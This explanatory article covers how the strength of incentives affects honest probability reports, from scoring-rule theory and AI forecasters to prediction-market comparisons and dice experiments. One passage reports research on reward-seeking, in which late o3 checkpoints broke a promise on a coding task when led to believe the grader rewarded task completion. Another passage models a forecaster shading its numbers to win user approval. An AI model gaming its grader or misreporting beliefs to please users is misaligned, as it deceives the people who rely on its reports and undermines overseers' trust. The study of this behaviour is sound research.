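# How incentive strength shapes honest probability reports from AI forecasters

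## Scoring rules and what can count as a stake for an AI model

Large language models now forecast elections, inflation figures and other events by stating a probability for each. Developers grade these forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment or reward. Human forecasters have worked under such rules for decades, usually for money or points, and the theory behind the rules assumes that the forecaster wants the reward. A language model has no obvious use for money, which raises the question of whether it reports the probability it actually holds, and whether that depends on the size of the stake.

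If a model believes an event has a 70% chance but reports 60%, its expected loss from the ten-point gap can be calculated once the scoring rule and the stake are fixed. Whether that loss influenced the report is an empirical question and much harder to settle, partly because "belief" needs a definition that works for software. A person's belief is the probability they hold, while a model's is the probability that best accounts for its answers and choices across many prompts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests a similar definition. The model's probability report is the number it states, which can differ from its belief.

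### What a misreport costs

A forecaster reports a probability $r$ for an event, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error, $(r - y)^2$, so lower is better. The log score, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It equals $\ln r$ if the event happens and $\ln(1 - r)$ if it does not, and higher is better.

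Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes the expected score by reporting its belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Both scores are strictly proper. For the Brier score, one line of algebra shows it. A forecaster with belief $p$ who reports $r$ expects a score of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (p-r)^2 + p(1-p).$$

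Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $r$ expects a penalty of $p(1-p) + (p-r)^2$. The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and no report can change it. The second term is zero only at $r = p$, so the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. Under the log score, the forecaster expects a score of $p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r)$. The slope of this curve with respect to $r$ is $p/r - (1-p)/(1-r)$, which is zero only at $r = p$. Because the curve bends downward everywhere, the expected score is highest at that point.

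Rules that look just as sensible can fail to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it believes an event has a 70% chance, an honest report scores 0.58 on average and a report of 100% scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same failure in forecasts of continuous quantities. A rule that pays one dollar when the outcome the forecaster rated more likely occurs is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster with a belief of 70% expects the same payment whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%.

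For any proper rule $S$, the expected loss from reporting $r$ while believing $p$ is the honest expected score minus the expected score of the actual report:

$$L(p,r) = \left[pS(p,1) + (1-p)S(p,0)\right] - \left[pS(r,1) + (1-p)S(r,0)\right].$$

With a Brier payment, the expected loss from misreporting is $(p-r)^2$. If the forecaster receives one dollar minus the Brier score, the model from the example loses one cent on average.

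| Report, with a belief of 0.70 | Expected Brier payment | Cost of the misreport | Cost under the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 79 cents | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 78 cents | 1 cent | 0.022 |
| 0.50 | 75 cents | 4 cents | 0.082 |
| 0.99 | 70.6 cents | 8.4 cents | 0.778 |

The log score penalizes false near-certainty far more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 99% adds 36 times as much expected penalty as reporting 60% under the log score, but only about eight times as much under the Brier score.

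Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 60% expects to lose only one cent on the dollar. A theorem by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps to explain why. The score is equivalent to a long series of small bets. Suppose a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens is offered at every price from zero to 100 cents, and the report is the highest price at which the forecaster buys. This forecaster passes up only the tickets priced between 60 and 70 cents, which by its own estimate are worth on average five cents more than their price. Those tickets make up a tenth of the price range, and the Brier score gives every price a weight of two, so the expected loss is $2 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 1$ cent. Small misreports always reduce the expected payment very little, because they affect only bets that the forecaster is nearly indifferent about.

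Raising the stake does not change the best report for a risk-neutral forecaster, meaning one that cares only about the expected amount. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) notes that a proper rule multiplied by a positive constant is still proper. Every loss $L(p,r)$ is multiplied by the same constant, so the loss from an honest report stays at zero. If the forecaster believes 70%, saying 60% costs it an average of 10,000 dollars when the stake is a million dollars, and a thousandth of a cent when the stake is a tenth of a cent, so 70% is the best report in both cases.

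### Why the size of the stake can matter anyway

That result applies to a forecaster who already has a belief, has no other interests, and picks the best number even when the gain is small. Real forecasters differ from this in several ways.

A larger stake can give a forecaster reason to do more research. In the model of *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), a forecaster pays for information only if the expected gain in score exceeds its cost. Suppose some research would move a forecaster from 50% to either 30% or 70%. Under the Brier rule, this research is worth four cents per dollar of stake, so if it costs five cents, the forecaster will do it for a two-dollar stake but not for a one-dollar stake. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) explains that theorists looking for the rule that best motivates research have to cap the payments, because otherwise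 the payer could scale up any rule to make the incentive as strong as she liked. In practice, higher pay has less effect than this suggests. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments with people and found that higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, with improvements mostly in judgment tasks where effort helps. For a language model, effort would mean longer reasoning or more searches, either of which could improve its belief without making its report of that belief any more honest.

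A forecaster that dislikes risk may also report a probability closer to 50% than the one it believes, because a report of 50% earns the same Brier payment whatever happens.

A competing goal is probably the more important case for AI. Suppose a model gains something by sounding less sure than it is, perhaps a user's approval, worth 0.2 cents for every percentage point it shades its forecast downward. If the stake is $a$ dollars, shading by a probability of $s$ costs $as^2$ and brings in $0.2s$, so the best amount of shading is $0.1/a$. At a stake of one dollar, the model reports 60% when its actual estimate is 70%, giving up one cent to gain two. At ten dollars, it reports 69%. Scale matters a great deal here because raising the stake increases the penalty for shading but not the gain from it. The useful quantity is therefore incentive strength, meaning how much expected payoff a forecaster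 loses by misreporting, relative to whatever else influences the report.

A forecaster may also report a probability out of habit. If it writes 60% because it tends to write 60% in similar passages, it is not weighing anything, so even a large announced stake may not change its report, though changing the habit might.

### Four kinds of stake for a model

When the forecaster is a language model, "stakes" can mean reward during training, a payoff described in a prompt, an imaginary currency, or real money in an account the model operates. These are easy to confuse, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

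Only reward in training changes the model directly. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn higher reward more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on questions about news events whose outcomes the researchers knew but the model did not, such as whether US consumer prices would rise at least 4.0% over the year to March 2026. For each question, the model wrote eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a forecast whose score served as the reward. Training then made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The researchers left out two common additions because either would interfere with the scoring rule's incentive: a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behavior, and group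 normalization, which divides rewards by their spread within the group.

Suppose a smaller group in which the model answers the same question with 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. With the Brier score as a penalty, the rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04, and the average is −0.135. Training then favors 70% and, even more, 80%. If the event had not happened, training would have favored 50% most. The answer 70% comes out ahead only over many similar questions, 70% of which resolve yes, and its average lead over both 60% and 80% is 0.01, the same one cent as before. The incentive therefore favors the honest answer, but only weakly. On any single question, the gap between answering 70% and answering 60% is either +0.07 or −0.13, so it takes roughly 340 resolved questions before an average lead of 0.01 is two standard errors above zero.

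A model can be trained with a scoring rule without knowing that a score exists or wanting a high one. It may just have learned to give better numbers. It may also have learned to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs of the second in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave them a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The task was not forecasting, but the result makes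 it plausible that heavily trained models treat a reward they only believe exists as a stake.

A prompt can state a payoff without the model receiving anything. Smolin and Wilder, for instance, offered models hypothetical bets that gain 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event occurs and lose one point otherwise. A model may respond as if the payoff were real because it follows instructions. It may also disbelieve the offer or take it for a test, which is why Højmark and colleagues instilled their claims about the grader through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) put a proper scoring rule in the prompt and compared the models' reports with beliefs inferred from their yes-or-no decisions. The two agreed more closely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. Close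 agreement is some evidence that the reports reflect the models' beliefs, but it cannot show that the scoring rule affected the reports, because the models might have given the same ones without it.

When someone keeps a balance of play dollars for a model, the balance can grow or run out and so limit the next bet, though nobody can spend it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, contrast PolyBench, a benchmark that simulates a model's trades on historical order books from the prediction market Polymarket, with Prediction Arena, where models trade with real capital. In Prediction Arena, the account's owner bears the losses, and the model receives only text about prices and a balance, much as in a simulation. Real money matters more to the model than play money only if the model believes the money is real and cares about the owner's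 loss, or if the developer retrains the model on the results. If the developer retrains it, the model's stake is the training reward. Xu and colleagues also warn that trading returns are no substitute for a proper score of the forecasts.

### Dishonest reports and poorly calibrated ones

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so one event that fails to happen after a 70% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated. Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into groups, often ten, by stated probability, measure the gap in each group between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

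A forecaster can have a low ECE without being informative. In Turtel and colleagues' test set, 28.5% of questions resolved yes. A forecaster who knew that rate and answered 28.5% every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.204. Before its forecasting training, gpt-oss-120b was worse calibrated than this constant answer, with an ECE of 0.110, but it was the better forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.186.

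Calibration also does not show whether a model is honest. A model that believes 70% and says 70% about events that happen 55% of the time is honest but poorly calibrated, while one that believes 70% and says 60% about events that happen 60% of the time is misreporting but perfectly calibrated. Training on outcomes favors that misreport. The belief $p$ appears in the theory of proper scoring because the forecaster uses it to choose a report, but a training step uses only the outcomes, so the frequency of the event replaces $p$ in the formula. Saying 60% then costs nothing, and the honest 70% costs one cent. Developers presumably hope that the belief changes along with the report, but they cannot determine from the score whether it did.

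Calling a report dishonest therefore requires a separate measure of the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, sixteen differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, and looked for a single hidden number per case that would predict all the answers. For the best models, asking directly for a single probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of that inferred belief. Weaker models did worse, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may not hold their beliefs as probabilities. A gap between report and belief can then arise because the model is bad at expressing its belief as a probability, without any intent to mislead.

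A model's stated probability also varies by chance and with the wording of the prompt. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences between the chains of reasoning they happened to produce. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), forecasts for the shortest horizon were more coherent when the prompt asked about the next three days than when it asked about the next two. So a model that says 60% once, after averaging 70%, has not necessarily shaded its report.

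Researchers can also look for a model's belief in its internal activity. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out right. In Eternis-Forecaster 8B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probes were much better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. But each GLM probe learned from 11,835 answers already marked right or wrong, so part of its advantage may be a correction it learned from those marks. The model may therefore have honestly reported a poor estimate, although the paper's title suggests that it knew better than it said.

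## Play-money and real-money prediction markets compared

People have long traded on elections, football games and film openings, some with real money and some with play money, which websites give out free and which can't be spent as cash. If human forecasters get careless when they have nothing to lose, play-money prices should be less accurate. Studies comparing the two since 2003 have had conflicting results.

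### How a price becomes a probability

The standard contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 65 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance of happening expects to gain five cents by buying, and someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain five cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until supply and demand balance. Observers then read a price of 65 cents as a probability of 65%.

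Traders don't report a probability directly, as forecasters scored with the Brier score do. Buying a $1 contract at 65 cents suggests that the trader thinks the chance is above 65%, but how much the trader buys depends on wealth and willingness to take risks as well as belief.

What the balancing price measures depends on how people bet. Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, models traders who care only about expected profit, so that each of them puts everything on whichever side looks cheap. Let $\pi$ be the price of a yes contract, $A$ the total money spent on yes and $B$ the total spent on no. A yes contract costs $\pi$, a no contract costs $1-\pi$, and the market needs equal numbers of each, so

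$$\frac{A}{\pi} = \frac{B}{1-\pi}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi = \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

A price of 60 cents then means that people with 60% of the money think the event is more likely than 60%. The average belief of all traders could differ from the price. If those people all believe 62% and everyone else believes 10%, the price is still 60 cents, but the average belief, weighted by money, is about 41%. The economist Charles Manski raised this objection to the usual reading of prices. According to Siemroth, other economists replied that the price is close to the average belief if traders dislike risk. In the example, the people who believe 62% expect to gain only two cents on each 60-cent bet, and cautious traders would not bet all their money for that.

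### The football season of 2003

The best-known comparison began when Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money site called NewsFutures, challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet a bottle of wine that real-money markets were more accurate. Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls the bet in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*. They recruited David Pennock, a computer scientist, and Brian Galebach, who ran an online forecasting contest. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) reported the outcome in *Prediction Markets*.

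The real-money market was TradeSports, a betting exchange in Ireland aimed at American customers. Contracts on both sites were worth 100 if a team won and zero if it lost. For 208 games in the first fourteen weeks of the National Football League season, the researchers recorded the price of the last trade on each site before noon Eastern time on game day. The traders did not know that anyone was sampling their prices. About 100 people traded on a typical game on NewsFutures. TradeSports did not report its number of traders, but trades there averaged $7,530 in total per contract, which suggests roughly as many people took part.

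The researchers also entered both sets of prices in Galebach's contest, ProbabilityFootball, against 1,947 people. A contestant who gave the losing team a probability of $q$ scored $100 - 400q^2$ points, which is the Brier score rescaled so that higher is better. A forecast of 90% earned 96 points if it was right and lost 224 if it was wrong, while 50% scored zero either way.

| Average over 208 games | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Contestants' average forecast |
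|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the losing team | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.468 | 0.467 | 0.476 |
| Contest points per game | 12.41 | 12.43 | 9.32 |
| Log score | −0.631 | −0.631 | −0.649 |

None of the differences between the two markets came close to statistical significance. Both markets were well calibrated. Favorites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of the time, and on NewsFutures the figures were 65.6 and 66.8%. NewsFutures ranked 11th in the contest and TradeSports 12th after fourteen weeks, and they finished the season 6th and 8th. The contestants' average forecast, entered as if it were a single player, ranked 39th at week fourteen, better than nearly all the contestants.

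Two other tests also failed to show that either market was more accurate. Trading at TradeSports prices using NewsFutures prices as a guide would have returned 4.8%, and doing the reverse would have returned 8.0%, so the best estimate probably lay between the two prices. A regression of wins on both prices gave them almost equal weights, 0.50 and 0.51. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues took this as evidence of equal accuracy, but the standard errors were above 0.7, so the data were consistent with almost any pair of weights.

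The two sites were also almost certain to score about the same, because their prices differed by only 3.4 points on average. Even if one site had priced every game exactly right, the other's Brier score would have been only about 0.002 worse, and it would take some 1,800 games for a gap that small to reach two standard errors. The study is good evidence against a large benefit from real money in football betting, but it provides little evidence about a small one. The similarity in prices is more interesting than the tie in scores, because people with no money at stake arrived at nearly the same numbers as people betting cash. They may have used the odds that bookmakers publish for every game, though Servan-Schreiber and colleagues doubt that both crowds simply copied those odds, since the two sites' prices did differ.

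### Better research or better-placed wealth

They explain the tie as two effects canceling out. A market has to get people to reveal what they think, give them a reason to find things out, and combine their opinions. Real money probably gives people more reason to find things out, as the number of analysts on Wall Street suggests. But it also gives the most weight to the opinions of the rich, and people get rich through inheritance, luck and skills unrelated to football. On a play-money site, everyone starts with the same small sum and can gain more influence over prices only by predicting well. Some NewsFutures traders had built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance.

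Siemroth's model gives a more precise argument for large stakes. As under a scoring rule, traders with more at stake have more reason to do research. They also buy more contracts, so the best-informed traders move the price most. Traders have a reason to look for evidence when their opinion is near the price, but not when it is far away, because then they expect no evidence to change their bet. In one numerical example, adding this search to the model cut the price's average error by ten percentage points. Traders in the model always bet on what they believe, so higher stakes improve the price only by improving their beliefs.

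A large play-money balance may have the same effect if its owner cares enough about it. A trader who has spent two years building one up might well guard it.

### Stock indexes, films and the same event twice

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events outside sports. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008) give the fullest account of these tests in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*. Real-money markets were more accurate on whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average would rise or fall that day, and on a small mixed set of events that included politics but also tennis and golf. The two types of market did not differ significantly on baseball, basketball or hockey.

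Rosenbloom and Notz offered two reasons. For team sports, anyone can look up the bookmakers' odds, so traders in either kind of market have little to discover. Elsewhere good public estimates are scarcer, and people who know something trade where they can earn money from it. They also argued that losing traders on a real-money exchange run out of cash and leave, while on a play-money site they stay and keep distorting prices. This is nearly the reverse of the 2004 argument about wealth, and the rules at NewsFutures partly support both arguments. The site topped up anyone whose balance fell too low, so bad forecasters could keep trading indefinitely, but they traded with small balances against people who had thousands of times more play money.

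Gruca and colleagues then studied films rather than sports. The Hollywood Stock Exchange is a play-money game in which the price of a "movie stock" predicts a film's box office over its first four weekends. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, sold contracts on ranges, such as whether *Die Another Day* would take between 100 and 110 million dollars in four weeks. For 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, the researchers compared the two markets' prices from the night before opening. They turned the Iowa prices for each film into a single forecast by fitting a bell curve to them.

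The average error was 31% for the play-money forecasts and 41% for the real-money ones, as a percentage of the midpoint between forecast and result. The difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.067$), and two films, *Tears of the Sun* and *The Fountain*, account for two thirds of it. Traders in the real-money Iowa market put an 87% chance on *Tears of the Sun* taking more than 60 million dollars, but it made 41 million. Anyone who had expected that result could have bought the winning contract for about three cents. The markets' log scores, based on the range each market favored, also did not differ significantly.

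This is a weak test of real money, though. In nine of the 19 markets, every trader was a business student who had received five or ten dollars to trade with as part of a course, and Gruca and colleagues suspect that people gamble more freely with money they were given. The two forecasts were also not independent. Anyone could look up the Hollywood price, and an earlier study, *The Effect of Electronic Markets on Forecasts of New Product Success* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2003), found that the Iowa film markets predicted only as well as that price. The errors of the two markets had a correlation of 0.93 across the 19 films.

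The film data also allowed a test of the idea that play money gradually flows to the best forecasters, which should make prices more accurate as a site ages. On 568 films from 1999 to 2002, the Hollywood Stock Exchange's average error on opening weekends fell from 37% to 30%, then rose to 33% and 36%, with no significant trend. Gruca and colleagues point out that the number of registered traders grew from 350,000 in 1999 to more than a million by 2003. The newcomers may have diluted the influence of the veterans, so the idea could still hold for a site with a stable membership.

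*Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) comes closest to isolating the effect of the currency. It covers 44,169 trades on iPredict, which ran both kinds of contract, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between platforms. Over all trades, play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate. When contracts on the same events were compared, real money was significantly more accurate. Both results can be true if the play-money contracts happened to cover easier events, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison of overall averages.

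| Study | Events | Real-money traders | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues | 208 football games | TradeSports customers | Neither |
| Rosenbloom and Notz | Team sports | TradeSports customers | Neither |
| Rosenbloom and Notz | Dow Jones direction and a small mixed set | TradeSports customers | Real money |
| Gruca and colleagues | 19 films | University members, often students given funds | Neither |
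| Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy | Identical events on one site | iPredict users | Real money |

Public information explains this pattern better than the alternatives. Real money brought no measurable improvement where traders could look up a good estimate from a bookmaker or the Hollywood Stock Exchange, but it helped with the Dow, where they had to keep up with a moving index. The mixed set fits this explanation less well, since bookmakers also quote odds on tennis and golf. Trading volume may also matter. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy found a relationship between order size and accuracy, and the Iowa film markets, with their ten-dollar accounts, were very small.

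### Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi

Today's platforms are far bigger, but they rarely have identically worded questions. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, and on Metaculus people state probabilities to earn points. The most useful comparison is *Calibration City*, in which a pseudonymous developer, wasabipesto, linked 931 markets across the four sites to their counterparts and graded each group together. In 2025 no platform led on every topic. Kalshi was ahead overall by a few percent, Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did best on science. Manifold ranked low, and one of its founders, Austin Chen, complained about the ranking in the comments.

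Manifold's low rank against Kalshi cannot be attributed to play money alone, because Manifold also did worse than Metaculus, which doesn't use real money either. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared 64 questions that appeared on both sites and found a mean Brier score of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, a significant difference. Metaculus had more forecasters per question and, according to the same analysis, its community forecast does not weight people by how much they stake, whereas Manifold's prices do. Differences in design and membership can evidently produce a sizable gap even when neither site uses real money.

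The strongest recent claim for play money comes from Servan-Schreiber (2026), who has run the play-money site Hypermind since 2014 and has a commercial interest in it. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* reports a Brier score of 0.119 for 1,141 Hypermind markets, against 0.165 for a set of Polymarket markets and 0.199 for a set from Kalshi. Most of Hypermind's questions concern elections and geopolitics, while both rivals did worst on sports. When he reweighted their scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics, they improved to 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. The questions still differed in wording, year and length, and he concludes only that the three sites are in the same range. Even this is some evidence against the view that real money improves accuracy outside sports. He also reports that Hypermind beat two real-money exchanges on Brexit,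 Donald Trump's nomination and first victory, and Emmanuel Macron's election, but he chose these four famous surprises himself.

The amount of real money may matter as well as its presence. PredictIt, an American exchange, long capped each trader at 850 dollars per contract. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored daily forecasts of the 2024 presidential race. Four markets without such a cap had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt had 0.219, and three models based on polls had between 0.241 and 0.252. Lower scores are better, so accuracy rose with the size of the stake, but this ordering rests on one election. A forecaster who gave Trump 58% every day would have scored about 0.176 when he won, and one who said 50% would have scored 0.25. If Trump had lost, the order would have reversed. Counting each state as a separate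 test would overstate the evidence, because Trump won all seven battlegrounds.

Clinton and Huang analyzed more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle and ranked the platforms in the opposite order. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that they found 93% of markets correct on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The researchers attribute Polymarket's lower accuracy to its near-unlimited stakes, which, as DL News reported, attract aggressive speculators and let a single trader move a price. However, they measured how often a market favored the correct outcome, and each site had its own list of questions, so a site with many easy questions would score well. Neither analysis settles whether capping stakes helps or hurts accuracy.

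Thin markets seem to be a problem even with real money. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the 2024 election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. A poll-based model was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.192 compared with Kalshi's 0.241.

### Honest traders and accurate prices

Crane and Strumpf could also see individual accounts, though not names. People who made a single trade on Kalshi's election markets put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns of any group. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume, put 64% of their money in the main contract on Trump, and had the best returns. Among traders with more than 100 trades, the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived. So the price could be accurate even while many customers bet on the candidate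 they presumably wanted.

Traders' holdings reflected their politics more clearly on PredictIt in 2016. Registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans placed 58%. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to the cap, which stops profit-minded traders from taking positions large enough to set the price. They may be right, but PredictIt was also a smaller site that drew people with strong interests in politics. We also cannot tell from the trades whether a Democrat who bought Clinton contracts sincerely overrated her chances, which would be an honest mistake, or just liked owning them, which would make the purchase a misreport.

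The same ambiguity appears on Manifold, where people open markets on whether they will finish a draft or go to the gym. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that these markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Traders may be too optimistic about other people, or they may be trying to be kind because they know the person is watching. Kindness would be a competing goal that a weak stake fails to outweigh. But Manifold's prices lean toward yes more generally, by around 8 points early in a market's life according to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, so kindness cannot fully explain the overestimates.

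None of these studies randomly assigned traders to real or play money. Traders chose their own site, and those who choose to risk their own money may already know more or enjoy gambling more. They may also work harder once they start trading, and the two kinds of market weight traders differently. Any of these factors could produce a difference in accuracy between two sites, or a tie. Even if NewsFutures traders had shaded prices toward their favorite teams, accurate traders with large balances could have profited by correcting those prices, and the final price would look unbiased. The profits of an AI agent trading from a real or simulated balance would be just as hard to interpret.

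Play money was also rarely worthless. The richest NewsFutures players could bid each month for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and Hypermind has paid its best traders 72,000 euros over twelve years. Manifold users cannot cash out their mana, but they have been able to convert it into charitable donations, as *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) notes. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) suggests that this incentive works especially well on Manifold because many users are interested in effective altruism, a movement about doing as much good as possible with one's money and time. Traders also compete for bragging rights, and prizes often depend on rank. Most of these comparisons are therefore between larger and smaller stakes, and none includes a group with nothing to gain.

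## Laboratory experiments that raise or explain the payment for honest reports

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign payments to people, which nobody could do with the traders on prediction markets. They can also ask about events with a known probability, such as a roll of dice, and compare each report with what the person should believe. In some experiments, paying more for honest reports, or explaining the payment in more detail, has made the reports less honest.

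### Guessing about dice for a month's salary

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, describe an experiment with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, a city they chose partly because the exchange rate let them offer very large payments. Each participant considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they picked one of 149 rows in a table, where every row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it did not. The payments followed the Brier formula, so someone who knew that an event had a 70% chance and cared only about the expected amount would pick row 105. The researchers read row 105 as a report of 70% and row 90 as a report of 60%. The instructions never asked for a probability, so a participant who knew the chance was 70% but picked row 90 was not lying.

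In the control group, participants could earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, or about nine dollars. A second group saw the same table with every amount multiplied by ten, which put the maximum slightly above a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group saw the large amounts but knew they were imaginary and that everyone would get a flat 3,000 francs. Four more groups had ordinary pay plus a bonus or a side bet that depended on the same event.

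Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's choices. The values below come from those curves and cover the events whose probability was easiest to work out.

| Group | 15% event | 70% event | 90% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 23% | 65% | 84% |
| Ten times the pay | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| Imaginary pay | 18% | 68% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 25% | 61% | 79% |
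| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 26% | 57% | 74% |
| Side bet that can double | 30% | 61% | 78% |
| Side bet that can quadruple | 27% | 57% | 73% |

The high-pay group's reports clustered closer to 50%. The comparison with imaginary pay is especially clean because both groups saw the same table of large amounts, but only the high-pay group could receive the money. Each set of ten events included two with probabilities of 3% and 5%, which called for very low reports. The average participant made 2.1 extreme reports (below 7% or above 93%) per easy set with imaginary pay, 1.1 with ordinary pay, and 0.02 with high pay.

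Imaginary pay made individual answers noisier, though. Participants in that group put two neighboring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times per easy set, compared with 1.1 times in the control group and 0.95 times in the high-pay group. For a 70% event, the average squared gap between report and truth, which includes both bias and noise, comes to roughly 0.014 with ordinary pay, 0.018 with imaginary pay and 0.028 with high pay. Small real payments would therefore work slightly better for someone relying on a single person's report, while imaginary payments would work better for someone averaging many reports, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

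### How caution grows with the stake

Armantier and Treich attribute the crowding to risk aversion. Under a Brier payment with a maximum of one dollar, a person who believes an event is 70% likely and reports that honestly earns 91 cents if it happens and 51 cents if it doesn't. A report of 65% pays about 88 and 58 cents. The lower report reduces the average payment by a quarter of a cent but narrows the gap between the two outcomes from 40 cents to 30, so a person who dislikes uncertain pay may well prefer it.

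To find the best report, let $u$ be the person's utility, meaning how much they value a given total amount of money, and let $W$ be their other wealth, in multiples of the maximum payment. A person with belief $p$ chooses the report $r$ that maximizes

$$p\,u\big(W + 1-(1-r)^2\big) + (1-p)\,u\big(W+1-r^2\big).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{u'\big(W+1-(1-r)^2\big)}{u'\big(W+1-r^2\big)},$$

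where $u'$ is the value of a little extra money. A person who reports more than 50% will be richer if the event happens. If extra money is worth less to the rich, the last fraction is below one, and the best report is lower than the belief.

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their total money, and they believe an event has a 70% chance of happening. With no other wealth, their best report is 65.3%. With 90 dollars elsewhere, it is 69.6% when the most they can earn is 10 dollars, because the payment hardly changes how rich they are. It falls to 67.8% when the maximum is 90 dollars and to 65.8% when it is 900 dollars. A larger stake can outweigh a competing goal, but it also makes this person's report less honest, because the distortion comes from the payment itself. Shrinking the payment brings the best report back toward the belief, but it also leaves less reason to think hard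 about the answer.

The control group's reports of 65% and 84% are almost exactly what square-root utility would produce if the students ignored everything else they owned. But that model cannot explain the high-pay group's reports. It implies the same report at every stake, because the report depends only on the ratio between the two payments. Armantier and Treich had therefore expected no difference between the two groups. They concluded that the students became more cautious, relative to the amounts involved, as the amounts grew.

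Exponential utility, $u(z) = -e^{-\theta z}$, behaves that way. It is also the assumption in Liu and Saona's paper of November 2026. With a Brier payment, the formula above becomes

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \theta(2r-1),$$

where $\theta$ is the person's aversion to risk multiplied by the maximum payment. Other wealth drops out. A $\theta$ of 0.76 turns a belief of 70% into a report of 65%, as in the control group, and ten times that $\theta$ turns it into 54%. The high-pay group reported 57%, so this simple model gets most of the way there.

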